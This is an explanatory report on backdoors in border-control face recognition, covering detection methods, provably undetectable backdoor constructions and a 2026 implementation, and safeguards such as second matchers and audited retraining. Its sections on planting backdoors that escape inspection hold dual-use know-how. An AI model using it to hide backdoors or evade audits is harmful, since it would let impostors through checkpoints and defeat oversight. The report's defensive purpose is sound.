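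*Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022) trained a second network to recognise poisoned images and added noise to the ones it flagged. The attack then succeeded at most 20% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 2.4%. But a defender needs examples of poisoned images to train such a network, and a border agency is unlikely to have any.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, don't need such examples. The August 2025 experiments in *From Detection to Correction* gave five commercial models the same instruction to look for patches, stickers, unnatural make-up, odd noise and accessories that seem pasted in. An image counted as poisoned if at least three models reported something suspicious. The test used 100 photos from each of two public face collections, and 27 of the 200 photos were poisoned. The vote caught all 27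 and wrongly flagged one of 83 clean photos in one collection and five of 90 in the other.

Catching 27 out of 27 means the true detection rate could still be as low as about 87%. At gates with 10,000 travellers a day, false alarms would send between 120 and 560 people to an officer, in addition to the roughly 100 who already fail to match. The models also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 43 of the 90 clean celebrity photos and missed three of the ten poisoned ones, while GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on either collection. Newer models should do better than most of these.

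Another problem is that the triggers in this test were digital. The model was instructed to look for signs of editing, and real sunglasses show none. A model that flagged everyone in glasses would be useless at a gate. The method looks more promising for photos that arrive as files, such as passport application photos and training images, where a delay of a few seconds does no harm. The paper acknowledges that using outside services brings delays and privacy problems. An agency could avoid sending face images abroad by running an open model on its own machines.

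The same paper proposes repairing flagged images by changing the pixels step by step until a classifier trained on clean data gives the correct name. The researchers report that this worked every time, but the result is less impressive because the method has to know the correct name in advance. On one photo collection, it could also change each pixel by up to 66% of its full range, which is probably enough to get almost any name out of a classifier. At a gate, the only name available is the one in the passport, so the repair would push an impostor's image towards a match with the passport he is carrying.

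### Reconstructing the trigger from the weights

Someone with the weights can calculate how each pixel should change to push the network towards a chosen output, and so work back from a suspected result to a pattern that causes it. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the best-known early method of this kind. For each person the network can identify, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the network identify everybody as that person. This pattern normally covers much of the face. If the person is a backdoor's target, a much smaller pattern is enough because the trigger works as a shortcut, so an unusually small pattern is suspicious.

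The method relies on a small trigger and a fixed list of names. Glasses and make-up cover a large part of the face, so the pattern for the target may not stand out from the patterns for other people. A feature extractor at a border also has no such list to check.

Raj and colleagues dealt with the first of these problems. For a target name *t*, they search for a pattern *v* that minimises

average over *x* of loss(*f*(*x* + *v*), *t*) + λ₁ TV(*v*) + λ₂ ‖*v*‖₁

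The loss is low when the network identifies the altered photo as *t*. The last term penalises large patterns, much as Neural Cleanse does. TV(*v*), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it favours smooth shapes with few edges, like those of real objects. The two λs set the weight of each penalty.

The resulting pattern is usually a blur that nobody could wear. The second step compares it with a catalogue of 50 real accessories, including hats, sunglasses, fake moustaches and bow ties. For each accessory, the method finds the position and size that best fit the blur, pastes the accessory onto test photos at that position and size, and counts how often the network identifies the person as the target. The catalogue held objects similar to the attacker's, but not the exact ones.

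The 74% success rate reported earlier, for finding the right kind and colour of object within five guesses, fell to 66% when the researchers used the size penalty without the smoothness penalty. The method's advantage over brute force, which pastes every object in many positions, grew when they added 101 unrelated objects to the catalogue. The method then succeeded 68% of the time and brute force 38%. When the trigger was a combination of two objects, the method identified the right pair only 20% of the time, and brute force never did. But the pairs the method suggested still fooled the network 89% of the time on average, so a defender would have had good evidence of a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger.

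In those tests the defender already knew the network had a backdoor. Determining whether a network has one is harder. On ten clean and ten backdoored networks, Raj and colleagues detected 94% of the backdoored ones but also flagged half of the clean ones. If one product in a hundred had a backdoor, the method would flag about 50 clean products along with it. The researchers think the false alarms reveal accidental triggers, objects that happen to fool a clean network. An agency would want to know about these triggers too, but it couldn't use them to accuse a vendor.

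All of these networks named people from a fixed list. For an all-to-one backdoor in an extractor, a defender could drop the target name and look for a pattern that brings different people together, by maximising the average of

cos(*f*(*x* + *v*), *f*(*y* + *v*))

over photos *x* and *y* of different people. Raj and colleagues did not test this version. It would also find patterns in clean extractors, since the wearable mask that Chen, Shen and colleagues designed does exactly this without a backdoor. The defender would have to judge whether the suspect's pattern was unusually small or simple, and for that she would need clean extractors to compare it with.

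A trigger that works for only one impostor is even harder to find, because the search has to include photos of that person. A network that recognizes 10,000 people has about 100 million possible pairs of impostor and victim.

These methods suit the spoof detector better than the extractor, because a spoof detector often has only two output classes. Le Roux and colleagues recommend protecting the spoof detector with existing defences for classifiers.

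### Checking for unusual weights

A defender can also use the weights to check whether honest training could have produced them. Unnervik's doctoral thesis, *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (2024), tests this approach on FaceNet. The defender trains many clean networks with the architecture and training data that the supplier claims to have used, then fits a statistical model to the weights in one layer. If the suspect network's weights are too improbable under that model, the defender rejects the network.

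In the first experiment, the attacker changed only the last layers, and the method correctly separated 12 clean networks from 22 backdoored ones. In the second, the attacker also changed an earlier layer. Even with 135 clean networks to learn from, the method rated a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one between 45% and 78% of the time, depending on the layer examined, compared with 50% by chance. Unnervik suspects that the traces become fainter as they spread over more layers.

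The networks in the first experiment also started from the same pretrained weights, which makes them easier to compare than networks from different suppliers. A border vendor may refuse to disclose its training data, and few agencies could afford to train dozens of extractors to check one. The method would suit a laboratory that wants to check a popular public model whose training procedure is published.

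A detector can also learn from examples of tampered models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, based its TrojAI programme on this idea. Developers had labelled sets of clean and backdoored models to train their detectors on, and NIST tested the detectors on other sets containing both kinds. A border agency has one or two extractors to inspect and no such collection for training. A detector trained on other attackers' backdoors may also miss one built differently.

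### Comparing two extractors

Two extractors from different suppliers are unlikely to contain the same backdoor. If one of them suddenly sees a different person, the other should disagree. Their embeddings can't be compared directly, because each network arranges faces in its own way, but a simple formula can translate one arrangement into the other reasonably well:

**e**′ = W**e** + **c**

Here **e** is the embedding from the first extractor, and **e**′ is its translation. The defender learns the table of numbers W and the list **c** from ordinary photos by making **e**′ as similar as possible to the second extractor's embedding of the same photo. About 13,000 photos without names are enough, and the calculation takes seconds on a home computer's graphics card. At the gate, both extractors process each image. The system raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between **e**′ and the second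 extractor's embedding falls below a cut-off.

*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* tests this on backdoors that let one impostor pass as one victim. The suspect model was always a backdoored FaceNet. The table shows the share of triggered images that the pair missed when the cut-off was set to falsely flag 0.1%, 1% or 5% of clean images.

| The suspect's partner | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
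|---|---|---|---|
| A clean FaceNet | 14.5–47.4% | 0.6–13.2% | 0–4.4% |
| A FaceNet with a different backdoor | 42.9–76.5% | 12.2–31.2% | 2.0–3.6% |
| An InsightFace model with a different design and training data | 75.6–91.3% | 32.4–49.3% | 1.9–12.8% |

At 1% false alarms, the average over all pairs is 22%. For an agency that buys its second extractor elsewhere, the last row is more relevant, and the average there is about 38%. The two FaceNets probably agree better on clean images because they share a design and a training set, so a smaller disagreement stands out. But extractors with a common origin are also more likely to share a backdoor, and the method can't detect one that both contain.

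At 10,000 travellers a day, the 1% setting would roughly double the number of people sent to an officer, and the 5% setting would add 500. An alarm wouldn't prove tampering. At the 5% setting, 13% to 31% of images with a trigger raised an alarm even though neither network had a backdoor, because the pattern on the face alone made them disagree.

Le Roux and colleagues expect the method to work on all-to-one backdoors too, though they did not test it. They object that it needs at least one extractor known to be clean. Pairs of two backdoored networks still caught most triggered images at the 1% setting (second row of the table), which partly answers this objection. Their other objection, that a gate may lack the computing power to run several networks, is fair. The paper that proposed pairing acknowledges that its backdoors were imperfect, but argues that a more effective one would be easier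 to catch because it would move the embedding further. The triggers were digital, so this has yet to be shown with real objects.

The contract should require access to the embeddings, because the agency needs them and a vendor may supply only match scores or templates in a secret format. When an alarm occurs, investigators can start with an image that probably contains the trigger and the two identities that the extractors disagree about.

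### Watching the network learn

A vendor that trains its own extractor can also observe which patterns the network learns first. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that faces with a trigger usually started to match one another earlier in training than photos of the same person did. A simple pattern seems easier to learn than a face. They used this observation to design a defence called Early Identity Pruning.

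During training, an extractor has a temporary output for each person in the data. The defence counts how often the extractor identifies each person correctly. Every 500 batches (small groups of images processed between adjustments), it removes the person the extractor recognises best, until it has removed ten people. If an attacker has labelled the triggered images as one person, that person is likely to be among the first removed, and the extractor then stops responding to the trigger.

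In tests on five extractor designs, the attack success rate fell to zero by batch 3,000, when the procedure had removed at most six people. The finished networks were about as accurate as clean ones, even though the procedure had removed nine innocent people's photos. Implementers should follow the written description of the defence, because the printed pseudocode selects the person with the lowest accuracy instead of the highest.

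The defence needs control of the training because a finished network contains no record of what it learned first, so an agency can't run it on a delivered product. It protects an honest vendor from a dishonest data supplier, but a dishonest trainer would skip it or add the backdoor afterwards. A supplier who knew about the defence might try to make the trigger slower to learn, and the experiments did not test this.

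Le Roux and colleagues also advise vendors to use data on many people and to cap the number of images per person. In their tests, the model did not learn the backdoor when the average training batch contained less than one poisoned image. With a cap of 100 images per person in a collection of five million images, one false identity could make up at most 0.002% of the data, well below the level at which their attack stopped working. A supplier could still use several false identities, so a vendor should also limit the share of the data that comes from any one supplier.

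Older methods look for poisoned images after training, and need both the data and the weights. Activation clustering runs the training images through the trained network and checks whether the images labelled with one name fall into separate groups. Spectral signatures look for outliers among the images with the same name. Both could in principle work on an extractor, since its training images are labelled with names, but neither had an open-set evaluation in the comparison of ten methods.

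### Backdoors that provably escape inspection

All these methods rely on the attacker having left a trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a careful attacker has to leave one.

Suppose honest training produces a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. The attacker's procedure produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. With the key, he can change any input *x* slightly into an input *x*′ for which *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *A*, the difference

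|Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = "backdoor"] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = "backdoor"]|

is negligible. In other words, the test accuses honest classifiers practically as often as tampered ones. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, and "negligible" that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. The definition has a weaker form, for tests with only query access, and a stronger one, for tests with weight access.

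#### Any classifier, under query access

The first theorem covers every training procedure for such classifiers. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, the same kind of safeguard that protects the photo in a passport chip. The check reads fine details of the input as a message and its signature. It determines the output if the signature is valid, and otherwise the output is the same as the original classifier's. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find any input on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

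A complete 1:1 gate is a classifier in this sense, since it takes two images and outputs "match" or "no match". The attack is difficult there because a traveller can't edit the picture the gate's camera takes, whereas the bank customer in Goldwasser and colleagues' example can change the last few digits of the loan she requests. They mention that error-correcting codes would let the signature survive small disturbances, but a gate also crops, resizes and aligns the face. Le Roux and colleagues saw a finely detailed trigger lose its effect in a system that does this. The theorem is more worrying for systems that accept uploaded photos or where an attacker can inject an image behind the camera.

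A signature would also let the planter sell altered inputs without losing control of the backdoor, as he would if he sold a visible trigger. Seeing any number of these inputs doesn't help a buyer produce a new one.

An auditor with access to the weights might notice the signature check, since the construction isn't designed to hide it, but she still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

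#### Two simple models, under weight access

The second theorem gives a much stronger guarantee for a much simpler model. A classifier with random Fourier features has one hidden layer, whose weights *gᵢ* and offsets *bᵢ* are random numbers that nobody trains. Training sets only the output weights *wᵢ*:

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)))

The attacker runs the correct training procedure on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. He chooses them so that, for a secret key *k*, each *gᵢ* · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then turns the angle inside every cosine by an extra half-circle. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos(θ), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

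Telling these numbers from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption systems on them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Hiding that backdoor relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

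A deep face extractor falls outside both cases. Training adjusts all of its many layers, including any random numbers in which an attacker had hidden a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their backdoor could survive that. Their definition also concerns a classifier with two possible answers, not an extractor. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a deep extractor can hide a backdoor from someone who has its weights, but it also gives a defender no reason to think that inspection will succeed.

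A client that hires an outside trainer should supply the random numbers used in training. Even if the client finds a way to verify that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data, a trainer who chose those numbers could still have planted a backdoor.

### Building one with ordinary software

In September, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) released a program that implements the second theorem, which they describe in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. The theorem was four years old, but they had no published program to start from. Theirs uses only two standard Python numerical libraries. One of the researchers has a US National Security Agency address, and the others are at Old Dominion University.

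The researchers' backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The correct key reversed 86.9% of the backdoored classifier's answers. The researchers traced the remaining failures to one setting, and after they changed it, the key worked at least 99.8% of the time. They ran six statistical checks, three on the random weights and three on the classifier's behaviour, and none distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one.

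Those checks are weaker evidence than they appear. To test whether the checks were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues applied them to two clean classifiers and again found no difference. This shows that the checks don't raise false alarms, but the researchers would have had to try them on a badly hidden backdoor to show that they can detect one.

A random key also changed about half of the answers. The researchers take this as a sign that only the real key works, since chance would give the same result. But it also means that an arbitrary shift of that kind made the classifier's answers practically random, and a face recogniser that unstable would fail its acceptance test.

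The inputs had at most 128 numbers each, compared with 37,632 in a colour face crop of 112 by 112 pixels. The hardness of the lattice problems describes what happens as the problems get larger, and Collins and colleagues do not claim that the sizes they used are large enough to be secure. They also didn't try a detector that chooses its queries based on earlier outputs. They point out that someone with stored inputs might notice the same change recurring in unrelated images. They did show that building such a backdoor takes ordinary programming skills.

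#### If the cryptography fails

Both theorems assume that certain problems are hard, which nobody has proved. A fast method for solving the lattice problems would remove the support for the random Fourier features result, but it wouldn't necessarily give a way to detect the backdoor. The proof shows only that a detector could be used to solve the lattice problems.

The query-access theorem is more robust, because an attacker whose signature scheme was broken could switch to another as long as any one-way function remained. If none did, no digital signature would be secure, including the ones on passport chips.

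### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A vendor that suspects a network has a backdoor can try to remove it by retraining the network on its own data. Yao and colleagues found that this worked if the retraining included early enough layers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it can also fail completely, because anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. A vendor should notice this, however, since a network that doesn't change when trained on new data is plainly abnormal.

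Other methods remove the neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, or train the network to imitate a cleaner version of itself. According to *From Detection to Correction*, these methods require access to the network's internals and retraining on clean data, which buyers of someone else's model often can't manage.

Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence called smoothing, which needs only query access. The defender adds random noise to the input several times and averages the outputs, so that a small change to the input can no longer reverse the result. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, but accuracy falls as the noise grows. Smoothing could stop a faint digital pattern, but sunglasses change the picture so much that noise strong enough to hide them would also hide the eyes.

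### What each kind of access can reveal

The table includes the check by Khan and colleagues, which compares a network's earlier and final layers. "Untested" means a method's experiments did not include that kind of backdoor.

| What the defender needs | Method | Trigger that works for anyone | Trigger that works for one impostor | Hidden or merged people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The images alone | Vision-language screening | Digital patches and make-up; real objects untested | Same, since it looks only at the image | No, because there is nothing odd to see |
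| Query access and a catalogue of objects | Pasting on every object | 56% within five guesses, closed-set only | Only with photos of the impostor | No |
| Weights and clean photos | Trigger reconstruction | 74% within five guesses, closed-set only | Only with photos of the impostor | No |
| Weights, training data and many clean networks | Search for unusual weights | Untested | Yes if only the last layers changed; otherwise unreliable | Untested |
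| Outputs of an earlier layer and the last one | Check by Khan and colleagues | Untested | Untested | Over 90%, unless the attacker also changed the earlier layers |
| Embeddings from two extractors | Model pairing | Plausible but untested | About 62% of attempts with unrelated extractors, at 1% false alarms | Untested |
| Control of training | Early Identity Pruning | Yes, in five extractors, if the poisoned images share one name | Untested | No, if someone edits the finished weights |

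## Safeguards that work without finding the backdoor

A border agency may have to run a face recogniser that nobody can prove is free of backdoors. It can still make a backdoor harder to plant and arrange the checkpoint so that one corrupted network isn't enough to let an impostor through. Each safeguard stops only some attackers. Several need little compute, because face extractors are small compared with most current AI models.

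### Training under supervision

An agency can rule out an outside trainer as the source of a backdoor by training the network itself. The computing is affordable. At 1,000 images a second (an assumed but realistic speed), one graphics card would take about 28 hours to go through a training set of five million images 20 times. A real project needs many trial runs, so it would take weeks. Few border agencies have lawfully obtained photos of 100,000 or more people, or staff who can train a competitive extractor, and both cost far more than the computing.

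An agency without its own team can ask the vendor to let an auditor retrain the model. The vendor gives the auditor the training program, data and settings, on the vendor's premises if the photos can't leave. The auditor checks the program for anything that treats particular images or people differently, chooses new random numbers, and trains the network again from untrained weights. The agency then tests and installs the retrained model. Retraining removes any changes the trainer or an employee made by hand to the original weights. Choosing new random numbers also addresses the risk, raised by Goldwasser and colleagues, that a trainer who picks them can hide a backdoor in them.

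Neither arrangement stops a data supplier from planting a backdoor, because the poisoned photos would also corrupt the auditor's model. If the training run starts from a public pretrained model to save effort, the publisher of that model also remains a possible attacker. In-house training shifts the insider risk from the vendor's employees to the agency's own, who may be no easier to supervise.

### Records, signatures and updates

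A record of origin lists, for every network in the gate, where the training photos came from, how large each supplier's share was, which pretrained model the network started from, which program trained it, and who approved later changes. A dishonest vendor can falsify the record, so it doesn't directly prevent an attack. But if a researcher later finds a backdoor in a public model, or the police arrest someone at a photo supplier, an agency with good records can quickly work out which of its gates are affected.

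Keeping such a record is easy for a new network but may be impossible for an older one, because the vendor may not know what went into a model it downloaded years ago. An agency should accept "unknown" as an answer, since a vendor that has to fill in every box may invent a history, but it should count that answer against the bid.

Signing a model file works like signing the photo in a passport chip. The gate checks the signature before it loads the file and rejects the file if someone has altered it. An extractor with 65 million weights is about 260 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so the check takes about a second.

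If only the vendor signs the model, an employee with access to the vendor's key can send a different model to a single airport. The agency can prevent this by having gates run only models with two signatures, the vendor's on release and the agency's after the acceptance test. The signed package should also include the spoof detector, the alignment program and the threshold, since someone who can lower the threshold can get an impostor accepted without a backdoor. Gates must refuse old versions, because a version that the agency withdrew over a suspected backdoor still has two valid signatures.

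Repairs need the same control as planned updates, especially where a vendor can reach the machines without the agency knowing, as the inspector general found at TSA. Each gate can compute a short code from the files it is running and report it to a server that the vendor can't alter. The main drawback is that an urgent fix has to wait for a new acceptance test, and an emergency procedure that skips the test gives an attacker an obvious way in. One compromise is to install the fix at once but have an officer check every traveller at the affected gates until the test is complete.

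### Proofs of training

Cryptographers are working on a way to check a training run without seeing the data. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the vendor first publishes a commitment to the dataset *D* and another to the model *M*. A commitment is a short code that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The vendor then proves that

*M* = Train(*D*),

where Train is the agreed training procedure. *ZKBoost* (2026), which builds such proofs for models made of decision trees, sets out three guarantees. An honest vendor can always produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces one must know a dataset from which the procedure yields that model. The proof reveals nothing else about the data or the model.

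Such a proof would stop a trainer from secretly changing the training objective or editing the weights afterwards, as in the attack by Zehavi and colleagues. A data supplier could still plant a backdoor, because the equation also holds when *D* contains poisoned photos. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes these proofs as showing correct training on "a committed dataset", and a commitment fixes the data without showing that they are clean.

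A buyer should also check exactly what a proof establishes. The proofs in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on language models, show an auditor that a model with the committed weights reaches a claimed value of the training objective on stated evaluation data. For a face extractor, that would amount to an accuracy test whose result the vendor can't falsify, but a model with a well-made backdoor would still pass it.

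According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), once a vendor has committed to its data, it can compute any function of the dataset and prove that the answer is correct. An agency could, for example, ask for the largest number of images under one name to confirm, without seeing the photos, that the vendor kept to the cap on images per person that Le Roux and colleagues recommend.

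The obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls proving training "substantially harder" than proving that a finished model gave a particular output. The 2025 framework reports that most early work covered simple models, and that researchers considered large neural networks out of reach until recently. It cites a system called zkDL, which takes just under a second to prove one 64-example training update for a network with 10 million weights.

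The training run described above has about 1.6 million updates of that size, so proving it would take up to 18 days. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, an extractor with 65 million weights would need about four months. That estimate is probably far too low, because an image network applies each weight at many positions in the picture, whereas the simplest networks use each weight once per example. If zkDL's test network was of the simple kind and the extractor uses each weight 100 times per face, the estimate rises to about 32 years on one machine. A vendor could probably divide the work among many machines, but it would still have to pay for all of it.

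On the same assumptions, an auditor could repeat the training run in about a day of computing. So for a face extractor, a proof of training makes sense only if the vendor refuses to give any auditor access to its data. That may change as the methods improve.

| Control | Who it stops | Who it does not stop | Cost for a face extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house training | Contracted trainer; vendor's employee | Data supplier; publisher of a pretrained model; the agency's own staff | About a day of computing per run, plus photos and specialists |
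| Repeat run by an auditor | Contracted trainer; vendor's employee | Data supplier | One more run, a specialist to read the program, and a new acceptance test |
| Records of origin | Nobody directly | Anyone who falsifies them | Low for a new network, sometimes impossible for an old one |
| Two signatures on each file | Outsider or installer who swaps a file; integrator who does so after acceptance | Anyone who tampered before the signing | About a second per check, plus careful handling of keys |
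| Control of updates and repairs | Installer; vendor's employee acting after acceptance | Anyone who hides a backdoor in an approved update | Slower fixes and repeated tests |
| Proof of training | Trainer who edits weights or changes the objective | Data supplier; publisher of a pretrained model | Possibly decades of computing on one machine |

### A second matcher from another supplier

No control in the table reliably stops a data supplier, so the checkpoint itself needs protection. One option is to run a second face recogniser from an unrelated company and open the gate only if both report a match.

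Suppose the first matcher has a backdoor that works 70% of the time, as in the same-day camera test by Le Roux and colleagues. The second is clean and accepts one stranger in 10,000. If their errors are independent, the impostor's chance of passing both is

0.70 × 0.0001 = 0.00007,

or 7 in 100,000. That is about one attempt in 14,000. The Entry/Exit System's rules allow a recogniser to accept one stranger in 2,000, so an impostor with a working backdoor would be worse off at this gate than one without a backdoor at an ordinary gate.

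Honest travellers pay for this with more failed matches. If each matcher wrongly rejects 2% of them, the share who fail at least one is

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396,

or about 4%. At 10,000 travellers a day, officers would see 396 people instead of 200. The real number should be lower, because a blurred picture or a very old passport photo tends to cause trouble for both matchers. If exactly the same people failed both, the total would stay at 200.

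The agency can also loosen the second threshold. Suppose the second matcher then accepts one stranger in 1,000 but wrongly rejects only 0.5% of honest travellers. The impostor's chance of getting through rises to 7 in 10,000, and the gate as a whole rejects about 2.5% of honest travellers. This trade-off may be better for a busy airport.

A second matcher requires a second licence and more computing power at each gate. But unlike model pairing, it needs no access to embeddings, so it works with two sealed products.

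#### What makes both matchers fail together

The calculation treats the impostor as a random stranger to the second matcher. More generally, the chance of passing both is

P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did).

An attacker will try to raise the second factor, and it can also be high by accident.

A shared origin is the most serious problem. If both suppliers started from the same public model or bought photos from the same company, the same trigger may work on both products. Let *q* be the probability that they share the backdoor, and assume that a shared backdoor always affects both at once. The impostor's chance is then

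0.70 × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.0001).

Even if *q* is only 1%, this comes to about 0.7%, a hundred times the figure for independent matchers. A second matcher with an even lower false match rate would hardly reduce it. Records of origin are more useful because they help the agency choose two products with no common ancestor.

Lookalikes are another problem. If an attacker merges two people who resemble each other, and the second matcher accepts that pair 30% of the time, the joint success rate is 21%. The partners might learn in advance that they are likely to be accepted by trying their photos on a similar commercial product.

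The trigger itself can fool a clean matcher if it appears in both photos. In the complete systems that Le Roux and colleagues tested, the strictest extractor had no backdoor but still matched 23.8% of pairs of strangers who shared the same digital glasses. Multiplying that by 70% gives about 17%, although a border threshold should lower the figure. The wearable mask is more worrying. Le Roux and colleagues used a mask pattern computed from extractors other than those in their systems, and it still made 97.1% of pairs match in one system. A pattern that covers much of the face can therefore fool unrelated networks at once.

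Two extractors also offer little protection if both depend on the same tampered face detector or spoof detector. The second supplier's product should therefore start from the original camera image and use its own face detector, alignment step and spoof detector.

Finally, a program must combine the two answers. If the integrator writes this program, the integrator can make it ignore one of the answers. The program needs only a few lines, so the agency can write it or have someone independent review it.

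#### Watchlists need the opposite rule

At a passport check, the gate should open only if both matchers agree. In a watchlist search, the alarm should sound if either matcher flags someone. Requiring both to agree would make matters worse, because one corrupted matcher would be enough to hide that person.

Suppose a backdoor hides a wanted person from the first matcher 97% of the time, and a second, clean matcher misses her 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, both miss her about 1.9% of the time. A poor watchlist photo would raise that figure, since it could make the clean matcher miss her far more often.

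Stopping travellers when either of two matchers flags them causes more false alarms. With 10,000 people on the watchlist and a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, each matcher wrongly stops about 1% of travellers. Two matchers would wrongly stop nearly 2%. At gates with 10,000 travellers a day, that is almost 200 people instead of about 100.

### Fingerprints, officers and passport photos

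A fingerprint check does the same job as a second matcher with less risk of a shared weakness, because no trigger on the face can affect it. It also tells lookalikes apart. It still has to come from a different supplier, because some companies sell both face and fingerprint recognition, and a dishonest one could tamper with both.

Taking everyone's fingerprints slows the queue, so an agency may prefer to check a random share of travellers after they have matched. Let *r* be the share it checks and *d* the chance that a check exposes an impostor. Over *k* crossings, the chance of catching at least one impostor is

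1 − (1 − *rd*)^*k*.

If officers check 2% of travellers and expose 90% of the impostors among them, an impostor has a 1.8% chance of being caught on a single crossing. That would hardly deter a state service that sends one agent across once. A smuggler who sold an all-to-one backdoor to 100 clients would face an 84% chance that officers caught at least one of them, and that client could reveal the trigger. At 10,000 travellers a day, officers would make 200 checks, which would take less than seven hours of their time at two minutes each.

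The selection of travellers for checks must not depend on the face recogniser's output, or whoever planted the backdoor could exempt clients from being checked. Where no fingerprints are on file, the officer has to compare faces, which will expose fewer impostors than comparing fingerprints would, especially if they are lookalikes. The comparison is more useful if the officer makes it before seeing the machine's result. When a check exposes someone the recogniser has just accepted, the agency should keep both images and the model version for investigation. Most of these cases will be ordinary false matches, but they are also the most likely to reveal a backdoor.

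Supervised photo capture makes it harder for an accomplice to get a trigger into a passport, but it takes years to have its full effect. If a country introduces it today and its passports last ten years, about 70% of the passports in use three years from now will still have photos taken before the change. Gates also accept passports from countries with weaker rules. Agencies can act faster on the photos they take themselves, for visas and first registrations. Controlling how photos are taken doesn't help against backdoors that work with ordinary photos.

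### Keeping images for a later check

Records from a gate can help expose a backdoor even after an impostor has got through. The agency saves the live image, the reference photo, the score, the threshold and the model version, then runs the images through another company's model. Saving only the embeddings is not enough, because another model can't use them. If the reference photo came from a passport chip, the agency has to save a copy at the gate, because the traveller leaves with the chip.

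A checkpoint with 10,000 travellers a day accepts about 300,000 pairs a month. The second model can use a loose threshold because it only needs to flag pairs of faces that look nothing alike. If it wrongly rejects 0.1% of genuine pairs and accepts 1% of strangers, a reviewer would get about 300 innocent pairs a month, along with 99% of the impostors who don't resemble the passport's holder. At two minutes each, the innocent pairs would take about ten hours to review. Several suspicious pairs with the same accessory, or several different faces accepted for one passport, would be strong evidence of a backdoor.

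Re-matching doesn't slow the queue, and it lets an agency check old crossings with methods developed later. Whenever the vendor replaces its network, the agency can run the new one on image pairs that the old one accepted. This is useful only if the new network has a different origin.

Privacy is the main objection to keeping face images. Thieves may target them, and some programmes delete photos soon after a match. An agency could instead keep images from a random 1% of crossings. If travellers used a backdoor 100 times, the agency would have a 63% chance of holding at least one image of its use, but after ten uses the chance would be only about 10%. The agency should store the images on a system that the gate's vendor can't open, so that someone there who planted the backdoor can't delete the evidence.

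### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Their technical protections must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data and of "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)".

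These words cover a dishonest photo supplier or publisher of pretrained models fairly well, but they fit a dishonest vendor badly. The duty falls on the provider of the system, and a provider that plants a backdoor is not an unauthorised third party to its own product. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves room for argument about how much protection is enough. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in Article 15 and want the technical standards that will add detail to it to connect its legal terms better with machine-learning research. The article mentions "technical redundancy solutions" as a way to make a system robust, so a second matcher is consistent with it but not required.

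#### Does a passport gate count as high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and two of its entries matter at a border. Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification, which excludes 1:1 verification systems according to the European Commission's *Biometrics* page. Point 7(d), as worded in eu-LISA (2024), covers systems for detecting, recognising or identifying people in border control, "with the exception of the verification of travel documents".

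It is unclear whether comparing a traveller's face with her passport photo verifies the document or recognises the person. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page gives examples on either side of this case. In these examples, point 7(d) covers live face recognition that compares camera feeds with templates in connected systems, but not software that checks the chip, the ink or signs of morphing.

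The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) come closer to an answer. They say that when travellers "actively present themselves for one-to-one verification against their travel document", a spoof detector used only to protect that comparison "remains part of that verification function" and does not by itself make the system high-risk under point 7. This makes sense only if the comparison isn't high-risk either. The most natural reading is therefore that Article 15 doesn't apply to an ordinary passport gate, although the Commission issued the guidelines for consultation and the final wording may differ.

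That result is odd, because most of the research on this threat describes impersonation at a 1:1 gate. An agency can correct it by writing Article 15's requirements into its contract, whether or not the law requires them.

If a gate also searches a watchlist, the search can make the whole gate high-risk, because the draft counts several AI components as one system when their joint outputs influence a decision about a person. Adding an officer doesn't change the classification. The draft requires an outside body to assess biometric systems that fall under point 1, while a provider can normally assess its own system if it falls only under point 7.

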